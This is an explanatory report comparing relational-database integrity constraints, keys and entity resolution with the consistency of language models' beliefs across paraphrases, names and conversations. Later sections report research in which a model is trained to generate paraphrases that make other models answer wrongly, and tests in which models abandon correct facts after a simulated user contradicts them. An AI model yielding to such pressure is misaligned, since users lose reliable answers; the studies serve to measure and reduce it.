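# Database integrity constraints as a model for enforcing consistency in machine beliefs

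## How databases keep facts consistent, and what a language model's belief is

A database is an organised collection of records that software can search and change. Most databases in business and government follow the relational model, which keeps facts in tables, and most of them have integrity constraints, which are rules that every permitted state of the database must satisfy. A bank can declare that no two accounts share a number, and the database software then rejects any change that would break the rule. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no comparable rules for the facts they state. A model may give one birthplace for a person and then a different one when the question is reworded. For several years researchers have tried to make models more consistent, some by checking answers against explicit rules, others by altering the models themselves or by giving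 them an outside memory. How far database methods can help depends on how a database enforces a rule and on what it means for a language model to hold a fact.

### Tables, keys and nulls

Database systems of the 1960s mostly stored data as trees or networks of linked files. A program had to follow the links to find anything, so it broke when somebody rearranged them. In June 1970 Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed in *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* that users should see only relations. A relation, in the mathematical sense, is a set of rows, each of which takes one value from each of several given sets. It can be written as a table in which the order of the rows means nothing and no two rows are identical.

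Two small tables are enough for most of what follows. The first is Person:

| id | name | birth year | death year | birthplace id |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie | 1867 | 1934 | 10 |
| 2 | Pierre Curie | 1859 | 1906 | 11 |

The second is Place:

| id | name | country |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Warsaw | Poland |
| 11 | Paris | France |

The schema is the declared structure of the database, meaning its tables, their columns, the type of value each column takes and the rules that apply. The id column in each table is a key, which is a column or set of columns whose value identifies exactly one row. Names make poor keys because two people can share one. The birthplace id is a foreign key, so its value must match a key of an existing row, here a row of Place. To find where Marie Curie was born, the software reads 10 in her row, goes to the row of Place whose id is 10 and finds Warsaw. It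 can also use the same stored data to find which people in the table were born in Warsaw. Codd wanted users to be able to supply values for any of the columns in any relation and ask for the rest.

A database marks a missing value with a null. A row for Marie Curie written in 1920 would have held a null under death year because she was still alive, but so would a row for a dead person whose death year nobody had found. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, requires a primary key (the key that the designer picks as a table's main identifier) to be unique and never null (*Constraints*, PostgreSQL manual). Other columns may hold nulls unless the designer forbids it.

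### What a constraint guarantees

Codd defined consistency for three things taken together: a collection of tables, a set of constraint statements, and the values that the tables hold at one instant. The state is consistent if the values satisfy the statements, however they came to be there. His own constraints mostly concerned redundancy, where one table repeats what others imply. Later work widened the idea to any sentence of logic. In a survey from the early 1990s, Bry, Manthey and Martens, in *Integrity Verification in Knowledge Bases*, define a static integrity constraint as a closed formula, one in which "every" or "some" governs each variable. For the Person table, one such formula is

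∀ i, n, b, d, p [ Person(i, n, b, d, p) → b ≤ d ]

or in English, nobody in the table dies before being born. Without the quantifier, "b ≤ d" has no truth value until somebody says whose dates are meant. With it, the sentence is true or false of the whole table, and a program can work out which. (Nulls complicate this a little. A comparison with a null gives null, and PostgreSQL accepts the row in that case.) An integrity constraint, then, is a sentence that must be true in every stored state. It is a sentence about the records. Everyone has a birthplace, but a rule that every Person row must have one demands that the database contain it.

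Checking every constraint from scratch after each change would be slow. Bry and colleagues survey methods that avoid this by relying on the database having been consistent before the change. If all existing rows obey the rule about dates, the software only needs to check the new row.

Defining a check is separate from deciding what to do when it fails. In 1970, Codd suggested that, instead of refusing the data, the system could log the inconsistency and notify somebody if it persisted, or run the checks as a batch, perhaps once a day. Current practice is stricter. PostgreSQL raises an error and does not store the offending data.

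Constraints can check that data is consistent, meaning that its statements agree with one another, but not that it is accurate. Suppose a clerk enters 11 instead of 10 as Marie Curie's birthplace id. The key is still unique, row 11 of Place exists, and the dates are in order, so the database breaks no rule even though it now places her birth in Paris. O'Reilly's *Constraints and Predicates*, an excerpt from the textbook *SQL and Relational Theory*, gives the example of a user who asserts that a supplier named Lopez is in Madrid. The software has no way to find out whether he is; it can only check that the assertion violates no constraint.

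Even when a constraint catches a problem, it may not show what went wrong. Suppose a user adds a Person row with birthplace id 12, but Place has no row 12. The user may have meant to type 10, or may be about to add Kraków as row 12. Codd discussed this problem in his original paper, using an example about suppliers and departments. He concluded that the system normally cannot tell a faulty entry from a missing one without asking somebody.

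A database can be consistent and still be incomplete. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from Wikidata, a public collection of structured facts. At the time, Wikidata listed the computer scientist Yann LeCun as a French citizen but omitted his American citizenship. The entry contained nothing false or contradictory, but a program that treats missing facts as false, as many database systems do, would have left him off a list of Americans.

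### How a language model answers

A language model is a large neural network whose weights, often billions of numbers, come from training on text. To answer a question, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, based on the text so far. Software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is finished, without looking up a row as a database would.

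Razniewski and colleagues showed the difference by prompting GPT-3, one of the largest models of 2021. It completed "Alan Turing was born in" with "London" at 83% probability, and "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington" at 21%. Turing never married, and Wikidata explicitly records that he had no spouse. GPT-3 had no equivalent record, only probabilities over possible next words. Models have improved a lot since then, but they still answer by prediction.

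So where would a model's "fact" about Marie Curie be? Surveys of model memory, among them *AI Meets Brain* (2025), distinguish three places:

- **The weights.** Training on many texts about Curie leaves the model disposed to answer "Warsaw".
- **The context.** This is the text in front of the model during one conversation: instructions, the user's messages, pasted documents and the model's own earlier output.
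- **An external store.** This is a record outside the weights, which could be a folder of notes or a proper database, and which software searches on the model's behalf.

The weights, the context and the external store can disagree. A user may paste a biography that wrongly says Curie was born in Paris, while the weights make Warsaw the more likely answer and the store has a null for her birthplace. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), weights do badly on rare facts and on facts that change with time, context is sensitive to the position and length of the text, and an external store can return the wrong passage. The survey also warns that context and store are hard to separate in practice, because a retrieved record reaches the model as text in its context.

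A model's weights also have nothing like a null, which marks a missing value in a database. *Route to Remember* (2026) describes experiments in which training put a user's history into a model's weights instead of a text file. The model did well on recent material but lost facts as they aged, and it could not detect when a fact had never been recorded. Keeping the history in a text file worked better for both old facts and missing ones.

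### A working definition of belief

Since no single cell holds the model's answer about Curie, researchers have defined belief by what a system does. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), which paired a language model with a store of its own answers, says that a system appears to believe a proposition if its answers are consistent with that proposition and with its other beliefs. In practice, the system should answer the same way across paraphrases and answer correctly about what the proposition implies. A model that believes Curie came from Warsaw should say so when asked either "Where was Marie Curie born?" or "What is Marie Curie's birthplace?", and it should also put her birthplace in present-day Poland and outside France. An earlier paper by the same group, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), says that belief comes in degrees, since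 a system may pass on most wordings and fail on a few.

In this report, a language model believes a proposition if it answers and behaves as though the proposition were true. This definition leaves open whether the model has inner experience, and philosophers still argue over whether "belief" is the right word.

Language models met this standard poorly in 2021. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) tested models with roughly 100 million parameters, which are tiny compared with current models. They gave the same output for 69.5% of paraphrase pairs on one set of questions, but for only 25.8% on another set built from Wikidata facts.

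Recent evidence is much more favourable. For *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 differently framed requests about each of 500 cases, covering screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden culprit in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. The researchers assumed that a model had a single hidden degree of belief about each case, between 0 and 1, and that a higher degree of belief always made a "yes" decision more likely. They estimated this number from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance; weaker models scored far lower. The result is mainly relevant to the paraphrase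 test, which the experiment extends from wordings to decisions. Each case had only one yes-or-no unknown, so the experiment does not show whether a model's beliefs about many related facts are consistent with one another.

Smolin and Wilder also asked what the belief belongs to. They let models reason for a while, then split the conversation into branches and measured beliefs separately in each. Beliefs shifted meaningfully during the reasoning, so a model partway through a conversation can believe something that a model with the same weights would not believe at the start of a new one.

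### Five conditions for enforcement

A database can enforce its rules because it meets five conditions at once. Each fact is a separate record with an address, names resolve to one key, the software can test each rule exactly, every write must pass a check that can reject it, and answers come from the records. The three places where a language model's beliefs may be located meet these conditions very unevenly.

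| Condition | Weights | Context | External store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, addressable records | No | Partly | Yes, if it holds records and not loose prose |
| One key for each thing | No | No | Only if somebody assigns the keys |
| Exact test of the rule | No | No | For typed fields, not for free text |
| A gate on every write | No | Partly | Yes, if there is no way round it |
| Answers read from the records | No | No | Only if software returns the field itself |

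**Separate records.** Changing Curie's birthplace in the Person table means changing one cell, but a model's weights have no such cell. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) calls memory in weights less transparent than memory stored outside them and harder to edit safely. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes text memories as made up of visible, editable units. Context falls in between, because anyone can delete a sentence from a prompt, but the same fact may remain in another sentence or follow from two others.

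Razniewski and colleagues held in 2021 that nobody could list the knowledge in a model, a claim that is now partly out of date. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 100 million assertions drawn from GPT-4.1 by asking it about one entity, then about every entity it mentioned, and so on. The paper puts their accuracy at 75% and finds inconsistency to be a major problem. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) offers a tool that extracts assertions in the same way on any topic and delivers them as a database in SQL, the standard language for relational data. Such a database can carry constraints like any other. But it is a copy, so correcting a row does not change the model, and its makers describe it as only a lower bound on what the model holds.

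A database can give each thing its own key, so that things with the same name stay separate. GPT-3 continued "Turing was a famous" with "mathematician", "computer" and "code", which belong to different things that share a name. Text in a model's context has the same problem, because it contains names and the model must work out what they refer to. An external store can have keys, but a person or a program must decide which names refer to the same thing. Giordano and colleagues had language models make those decisions while building their databases, and 78% of a sample of 61 merges were correct. Most of the mistakes merged related things, such as the German word for "sun god" and the Babylonian god Shamash.

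A database can test a constraint exactly, because comparing two stored values, such as 1867 and 1934, gives the same result every time. Beliefs in a language model's weights are not stored as values that can be compared, so a tester has to ask the model questions, and passing on ten wordings does not guarantee passing on an eleventh. *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints* (2023) encounters this problem with a database technique that rewrites a query so that it returns only answers that obey the constraints. The rewriting has a precise effect on a database, but it is unclear what the rewritten query would return from a language model, whose internal representation is hard to interpret. Sentences in a context or a notes file can be read directly, but deciding whether two of them conflict takes judgement, usually that of another language model.

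A database can check every write against its constraints before accepting it, but a language model has no equivalent check on each new belief. A training step adjusts many weights at once to make some text more probable, so a single claim such as "Curie's birthplace is Paris" never comes up for approval separately. Developers can test a finished model and decline to release it, but that accepts or rejects the whole model. Software can filter some of the text that enters a context, but a conversation has to let new text in, and that text changes the model's beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) reports tests in which 12 models were challenged in conversation about claims they had accepted in three subject areas. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, beliefs with weaker support from the model's other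 beliefs moved more on average than those with stronger support, even when the model had started out equally confident in both.

An external store can check every change before accepting it, provided that nothing writes to it by another route. Even a database's checks can miss violations. PostgreSQL tests a row-level rule only when somebody inserts or updates a row, so if a programmer later changes a function that the rule depends on, existing rows may violate the rule without any error.

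**Answers from the records.** When a program queries the two tables for Marie Curie's birthplace, it gets "Warsaw" because that is what the cell contains. An external store may satisfy the other four conditions but not this one. The software finds the right row and places it in the context, but the model then predicts an answer that its weights and the rest of the conversation also influence. *Route to Remember* reduces this problem by having the model answer from its weights first and then checking the answer against the text store. Software could also skip the model and return the field directly, which would fully satisfy the condition, but only for questions whose answer is already stored in a field.

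## Recognising the same thing: keys, entity resolution and paraphrase invariance

A key guarantees that no two rows of a table share an identifier. It does not guarantee that two identifiers stand for two different things. Suppose somebody adds an old university register to the Person table, and the register lists Marie Curie under the name she used before her marriage:

| id | name | birth year | death year | birthplace id |
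|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie Curie | 1867 | 1934 | 10 |
| 3 | Maria Skłodowska | 1867 | null | 10 |

The new row breaks no rule, because the ids differ, row 10 of Place exists, and death year may be null. But a query for people born in Warsaw now returns two rows for one woman, and correcting the birth year in row 1 would not change row 3.

The ids here are surrogate keys, numbers that the software assigns and that have no meaning outside the database. A natural key, such as a national identity number, comes from outside the database, and a uniqueness rule on a reliable one would catch the duplicate. An old register has no such numbers, so a designer might require each combination of name and birth year to be unique instead. That rule would still allow row 3, because the two names differ, and it would reject a second man named John Smith born in 1867. Also, under the SQL standard, a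 uniqueness rule does not apply to rows with a null in any column it covers, so a rule covering name, birth year and death year would let somebody enter Maria Skłodowska twice.

Entity resolution means deciding which records or names refer to the same thing. Databases need it before people can rely on each key to identify one distinct thing. Language models need something similar, because users refer to the same person by different names and ask the same question in different words.

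### Comparing two records

*Entity Resolution in Practice* (Pavani, Aluri and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure as blocking, matching and clustering. Blocking picks out the pairs worth comparing. A table of n records has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is about 12.5 trillion for the largest dataset in the paper's tests, with 5 million records. OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists from many governments, keeps an index of name fragments, passport numbers, tax numbers and phone numbers, and compares only records that share an entry (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, *OpenSanctions Pairs*, 2026). No later step can repair a mistake made in blocking. For example, an index of surnames alone would never bring rows 1 and 3 together, though an index of birth years would.

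In the matching step, software compares the two records field by field and weighs the results. The classic way to do this comes from Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). Each field has two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees when both records describe the same person. The second, u, is the chance that it agrees when they describe different people. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the score, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. With illustrative values, the two Curie rows score as follows:

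| Field | Result | m | u | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | log₂(0.95/0.01) | +6.57 |
| Birthplace | agrees | 0.90 | 0.02 | log₂(0.90/0.02) | +5.49 |
| Surname | disagrees | 0.80 | 0.10 | log₂(0.20/0.90) | −2.17 |
| Total | | | | | +9.89 |

The different surname lowers the total only slightly because m for surnames is only 0.80, as people change their names when they marry and clerks misspell them. Death year contributes nothing because it is null in one of the rows. Marie and Pierre Curie, by contrast, share a surname (+3.00) but differ in birth year (−4.31) and birthplace (−3.29), for a total of −4.60.

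A total of 9.89 means that this pattern of agreement is about 950 times (2^9.89) as likely if the rows describe one person as if they describe two. The probability that the rows match also depends on how common matches are. If 1 in 100 of the pairs that survive blocking is a true match, the probability is about 91%. If only 1 in 10,000 is, it falls to about 9%. Fellegi and Sunter therefore used two thresholds. Software links pairs above the upper threshold, keeps pairs below the lower one separate, and sends the rest to a person for review.

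The scores depend on accurate estimates of m and u. In a register of students from Poland, two strangers might share a birthplace 30% of the time, which would cut the birthplace weight from 5.49 to 1.58. Adding up the weights also assumes that fields agree or disagree independently of each other, both among matching pairs of records and among non-matching pairs. Families violate this assumption. Marie's sister Bronisława had the same surname and birthplace because they were born into the same family.

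### From pairs to people

Identity is transitive, so if records A and B describe the same person, and B and C do too, then A and C must as well. *Adaptive Graph Refinement and Label Propagation with LLMs for Cost-Effective Entity Resolution* (2026) adds that if A matches B and B does not match C, then A does not match C. Comparing keys always satisfies both rules because equality between numbers does. Match scores can violate them because software calculates each pair's score separately, using the fields those two records share.

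Suppose a third source has a row containing only "Professor Curie". It conflicts with neither Marie Curie's row nor Pierre's, so a matcher may well accept both pairs. The usual clustering method then puts every chain of matches into one group, so Marie and Pierre become one person even though their rows score −4.60 against each other. Pavani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a restaurant called Sakura Sushi. A record with only the name scores 0.91 against a branch in Portland and 0.88 against a branch in Seattle, and chaining merges the two branches without comparing them to each other.

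Pavani and colleagues measured the effect of chaining on six public datasets, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of proposed matches that are right with the share of true matches found. Their baseline attached each record only to its best match. Chaining raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885 on a set of bibliographic records, where it joined many versions of the same citation. On the 5 million records it cut F1 from 0.667 to 0.002, because common values linked unrelated records into enormous clusters. They conclude that chaining is safe when more than 90% of the baseline's matches are right. But in their own table, chaining lowered F1 from 0.889 to 0.771 on a dataset of towns and villages where 99.4% of the baseline's matches were right.

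Their remedy is to compare up to three typical records from each cluster before merging, and to abandon the merge if any pair conflicts. This raised F1 to 0.972 on the towns and villages and brought it back to 0.667 on the 5 million records, but on a music dataset with a poor matcher it reached only 0.277, against 0.540 for the baseline. They also use vetoes, which are fixed rules that override any score, such as "different phone numbers mean different restaurants". On the restaurant data, vetoes and stricter thresholds for sparse records together raised cluster purity, roughly the share of records grouped with their own kind, from 51.6% to 84.4%. A veto is an integrity constraint on merges, and someone has to choose the right field for it. A veto on birth year would correctly keep Marie and Pierre Curie apart, but a veto on surname would permanently block merging the records for Marie Curie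 and Maria Skłodowska, who are the same person.

A wrong merge usually does more harm than a missed one. A missed match leaves facts about Marie Curie split over two rows, but no facts are lost and a later match can join them. If software merges Marie and Pierre, the single row has room for only one birth year, so either 1867 or 1859 is lost. Every foreign key that pointed to Marie now points to the merged row, so a table of prizes would give Pierre the chemistry prize that she won in 1911, five years after his death. Undoing the merge requires a log of which reference belonged to whom. Errors can also spread. When analysts at OpenSanctions merge two people, the system automatically merges matching records of the posts they held, and about a third of the 755,540 labelled pairs in the published data come from automatic merges of this kind.

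### Language models as record matchers

Language models can do the matching step from a plain instruction, without estimates of m or u. Smith and colleagues gave models pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions and compared their answers with those of OpenSanctions' analysts. The rule-based matcher that OpenSanctions had been using reached an F1 of 91.3%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 99.0%, and GPT-5.2 Pro, from late 2025, reached 98.75%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, reached 98.2%. All these scores are somewhat inflated, because the automatic merges are all matches by construction and a program that always answered "same" would score 87.0%, but the gap between the rules and the models is still large.

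The matching rules link too many records. For example, they gave a match score of 0.98 to two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons who are both called Khalid Mehmood but have different identity numbers and different fathers. The language models' errors came mostly from names in different scripts, such as Curie's maiden name spelled Склодовская in a Russian record, and from treating small slips in dates or numbers as real conflicts.

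Language models help most when the records are messy. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compares a language-model linker with fastLink and Splink, two programs in the Fellegi–Sunter tradition. On North Carolina voter records with changed addresses, the language-model linker scored 97.5% F1, fastLink 96.7% and Splink 97.4%. On deliberately hard pairs from five subject areas, the language-model linker scored 83.2%, fastLink 64.8% and Splink 66.3%.

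Price is one obstacle to using large models everywhere. Pavani and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs about $450 per million pairs, compared with $12 for a small matcher trained on the large model's verdicts. Clustering is a more serious obstacle. Smith and colleagues prompted their models to look for conflicts, treat missing fields as normal, and answer "same" unless they found proof of difference. That instruction works well on individual pairs, but it would match "Professor Curie" with both Marie and Pierre Curie, which could put the two in one cluster. Smith and colleagues did not test whether the resulting clusters would be right, and an F1 of 99% on pairs does not establish that.

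### One question, many wordings

For questions, the counterpart of a good key is paraphrase invariance, which means that a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded. Researchers measure it by writing several versions of a question and comparing the answers, and the result depends heavily on how they score them. Suppose a model is asked five versions of "Where was Marie Curie born?" and answers "Warsaw" four times and "Paris" once. Its accuracy is 80%. Its answers match in six of the ten pairs of versions, so its pairwise consistency is 60%. It fails the strictest measure, which requires a correct answer to every version.

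Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) ran the first large test of this kind in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Their dataset, ParaRel, has 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is native to Y". They measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one right answer, and made the task easier by giving each model a list of suitable answers to choose from. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, models from 2018 and 2019 that are tiny by current standards. BERT-large was the most consistent, giving the same answer for 61.1% of pairs of patterns for the same fact. It was right on 48.1% of facts in the original wording, but on only 29.5% in every wording. For the birthplace of the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, it answered Amsterdam, Madagascar or Luxembourg, depending on the pattern.

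Some of that inconsistency comes from the test itself. Elazar and colleagues used "quasi-paraphrases", which can differ slightly in meaning. For example, "native to" does not mean quite the same as "born in". Later researchers have screened their paraphrases more strictly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept a paraphrase only if a language model judged it equivalent and a second program found that each version implied the other. Human checkers agreed with 92 to 98% of the results. The researchers then tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, with random sampling switched off so that any change of answer came from the wording.

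Rewording the questions barely changed average accuracy. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, correctly answered 38.3% of the questions in SimpleQA, a hard factual test, in their original wording and 37.4% on average across wordings. But its results were mixed for 29.7% of the questions, meaning that different wordings produced at least two of three outcomes: a correct answer, a wrong answer or no attempt. These gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The highest share of mixed results, 47.6%, came from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters on school mathematics, where GPT-4.1 had 15.1%. Larger models were generally more consistent, as were models that reasoned at length before answering.

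Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use the term "prompt multiplicity" for the same pattern, in which changing the prompt changes a model's answers to individual questions but leaves its overall accuracy about the same. They tested 16 open models, the newest from 2024, on eight benchmarks. On medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat scored 34.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across prompts, yet its answer changed for 60.5% of the questions. Most of their prompts differed in layout, not wording, and for the medical questions they only shuffled the answer options. They paraphrased questions on only one benchmark in their main results. The largest model of each family changed its answers to about 37% to 47% of the questions on that benchmark, but they did not check that the paraphrases kept their meaning.

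The comparison of two models is more informative than the headline figure. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy on the medical questions, 34.6%, but changed its answer on only 31.0% of them. On one question about a pregnant patient, it chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy, regardless of the order of the options. A user who asked twice would get the same wrong answer, without the warning that a changed answer provides.

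### Paraphrases chosen to cause failure

Ordinary rewordings of a question may miss the versions that a model handles worst. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small language model to find them. They first rewarded it for paraphrases that kept a question's meaning and varied the wording, then for paraphrases that made another model give a wrong answer. To test each model, they took questions it had answered correctly and counted how often it failed on a paraphrase that a separate language model judged equivalent.

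| Model | Wrong on a single paraphrase | Wrong on at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% |

These results are for SimpleQuestions, a set of simple factual questions that also supplied the generator's training data. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, GPT-5's rates were 6.2% and 14.6%. The figures are high partly because the generator was trained to look for wordings that make models fail. The test also used only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so it could not count wrong answers corrected by rewording, which Faghih and colleagues found happens often. Still, GPT-5 had the information needed to answer correctly, and a single rewording led it to a wrong answer about one time in ten. GPT-5, which dates from 2025, is the strongest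 model in any of these paraphrase studies, and its lead over the others suggests that current models fail less often.

Training on such paraphrases makes a model's answers more consistent. After Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on theirs, the share of SimpleQuestions items it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%. The share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%, so the model became more consistent without learning more facts. *RoParQ* (2025) reports a similar gain in consistency for Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions.

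Earlier turns in a conversation can affect a model's answer more than the wording of the final question. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, started with facts that a model had stated correctly in two wordings. A simulated user then contradicted the model for up to four turns. Once the model had accepted the false answer, they saved the conversation and asked the question again from that point, with different parts of the history removed. In a controlled test on 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly 16 times with the full history, and 42 times when the history contained only the original question and a neutral reply. This suggests that Llama could still produce the fact in most of these cases, but the conversation history often prevented it. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same test, the difference was not statistically reliable. Changing the wording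 of the final question made no reliable difference, although changing the wording of the user's objections did.

### Names without keys

A database that holds Curie's other names in an alias table first converts "Maria Skłodowska" to id 1, then looks up the birthplace for that id, so the lookup is the same whichever name the user typed. A language model has no declared step for resolving names. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without one in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They used Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from an alternative name to the article's title. For each fact, they changed only the subject's name in the question, so the right answer stayed the same.

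Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when asked for that of Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's. In a pilot study with 14,489 pairs of names, the model answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other in 23.7% of pairs. The counts imply that it got 49.0% right under the Wikipedia title and 33.8% under the alternative name. The full study covered 13 models, including GPT-4o mini, and none was perfectly consistent. Changes in spelling and punctuation did little harm, but pseudonyms, birth names and especially initials did more. This inconsistency also affects model editing, since a model whose weights have been edited to change a fact under one name may still give the old answer under another.

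The names are not wholly separate entries either. Nishida and colleagues counted how often each name appeared in the training text of ten of the models, and how often each person or thing appeared under any of its names. For Pythia-12B and Wikipedia titles, the total for all names predicted accuracy, and the count for the title alone added nothing once they controlled for that total. Text about "Maria Skłodowska" therefore seems to improve answers about "Marie Curie", as it would if the two names partly shared an entry. Elazar and colleagues had earlier found less sharing in BERT, whose internal representations of questions about capital cities mostly grouped by sentence pattern and only rarely by country.

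Recognising that two names match is also a separate ability from using the match. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names belonged to the same thing, its balanced accuracy was 52.2%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Much newer models match records almost perfectly in the OpenSanctions tests, but those prompts contain both records and an instruction to compare them. A user who asks where Maria Skłodowska was born supplies only one name and doesn't request a comparison. Whether a model connects that name to the person's other name when answering depends on its training, and no rule requires it to.

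### Questions that only look alike

A key has to distinguish different things as well as identify the same thing consistently, and paraphrase tests mostly check for consistency. Elazar and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for each relation, whatever the subject, and it is 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate. In one experiment, they trained BERT to agree across wordings and left out its ordinary language training. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, while accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

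A small change in wording can change the meaning. "Where was Marie Curie born?" and "Where was Marie Curie buried?" differ in one word, and the answers are Warsaw and Paris. "Where was Marie Curie's husband born?" contains her name but is about someone else. A model that ignored such differences would score very well on ParaRel. BERT-era models did ignore some of them. Elazar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models completed "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" in the same way.

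It is hard to generate paraphrases that keep the original meaning. When Yu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B to paraphrase TruthfulQA questions, only 64.7% of the paraphrases kept the original meaning, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The figure was 87.5% for their specially trained generator and 96.4% for DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, though that last score may be generous because DeepSeek-V3 was judging its own output. Nishida and colleagues tested Pythia-12B on names, using false matches made by changing a single letter or substituting a similar but different person or thing. It rejected 71.1% of the false matches, but it also rejected two thirds of the true ones, so it was rejecting most pairs whether or not they matched.

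Chains cause the same problem for paraphrase as for record matching. "Where was Marie Curie born?" is close to "Where was Marie Curie from?", which is close to "What was Marie Curie's nationality?" Each question looks like a paraphrase of the one before, but the first and last have different answers, because she was born in Warsaw and became a French citizen by marriage. The middle question, like "Professor Curie", is vague enough to match both neighbours. A useful test of invariance would therefore score a model both on giving the same answer to true paraphrases and on giving different answers to near-paraphrases with different meanings. Testing only true paraphrases cannot distinguish a model that understands a question well from one whose answer depends little on it.

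### Asking in a standard form

One response is to translate every question into a standard form before the model answers it. "Where was Marie Curie born?", "What is Marie Curie's birthplace?" and "Maria Skłodowska was a native of which city?" would all become something like *birthplace of person 1*. A model that received only that text, in a new conversation and with random sampling off, would give the same answer to all three.

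This supplies part of a key, and how much it supplies depends first on the translation. *CARAT* (2026), which deals with text descriptions of crystals, lists the requirements for a good standard form: applying the procedure a second time changes nothing, reordering the input gives an identical result, and no information is lost. Its form met these requirements on all 170,290 descriptions in the collection, and training a model on it instead of a longer form raised the test score by 11.8 percentage points. But an ordinary program can standardise crystal descriptions because they are already structured data, whereas free text usually requires another language model, which is itself sensitive to wording.

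One way to measure that sensitivity is to translate textbook theorems into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. This is a strict kind of standardisation. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro translated between 17.2% and 22.5% of theorems and proofs fully correctly, depending on the style of the English text. *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) found the same weakness in two other models and points to similar findings for translating questions into SQL. A question about a birthplace is far easier to translate than a proof, so the error rate should be much lower, but if the translator confuses *born* with *buried*, every user who phrases the question that way gets the same wrong answer.

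Names are the most promising part to standardise. By a rough estimate from Nishida and colleagues' pilot figures, replacing each alternative name with the Wikipedia title would have raised Pythia-12B's accuracy on those questions from 33.8% to 49.0%. In 608 pairs, though, the model was right with the alternative name and wrong with the title, so the replacement would have introduced errors.

Having the model reword the question itself is less reliable. Faghih and colleagues asked seven models to write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question and then answer it with those paraphrases in view. That is not a standard form, but it tests whether rewording alone helps a model find the fact. Four of the seven show the range of results, in percentages of questions before and after:

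| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |

Six of the seven models gave more correct answers, which Faghih and colleagues count as an improvement. But for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 8B, wrong answers rose far more than correct ones. Rewording mainly made those two models guess more often, and a slightly smaller share of their attempted answers was correct. Only GPT-4.1 gave more correct answers with almost no increase in wrong ones.

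Starting a new conversation for each standard question removes the influence of earlier text, including evidence that should affect the answer. When a model had changed its answer, Dutta and colleagues asked the question again in two new conversations, with different wording in each, and accepted the answer only if both agreed. In 200 cases where the model was pressed towards a false answer, the number in which it stuck to that answer fell from 2 to 0. In a separate 200 cases where the user's correction was true, the number of correct final answers fell from 163 to 0 because the new conversations did not contain the evidence for the correction.

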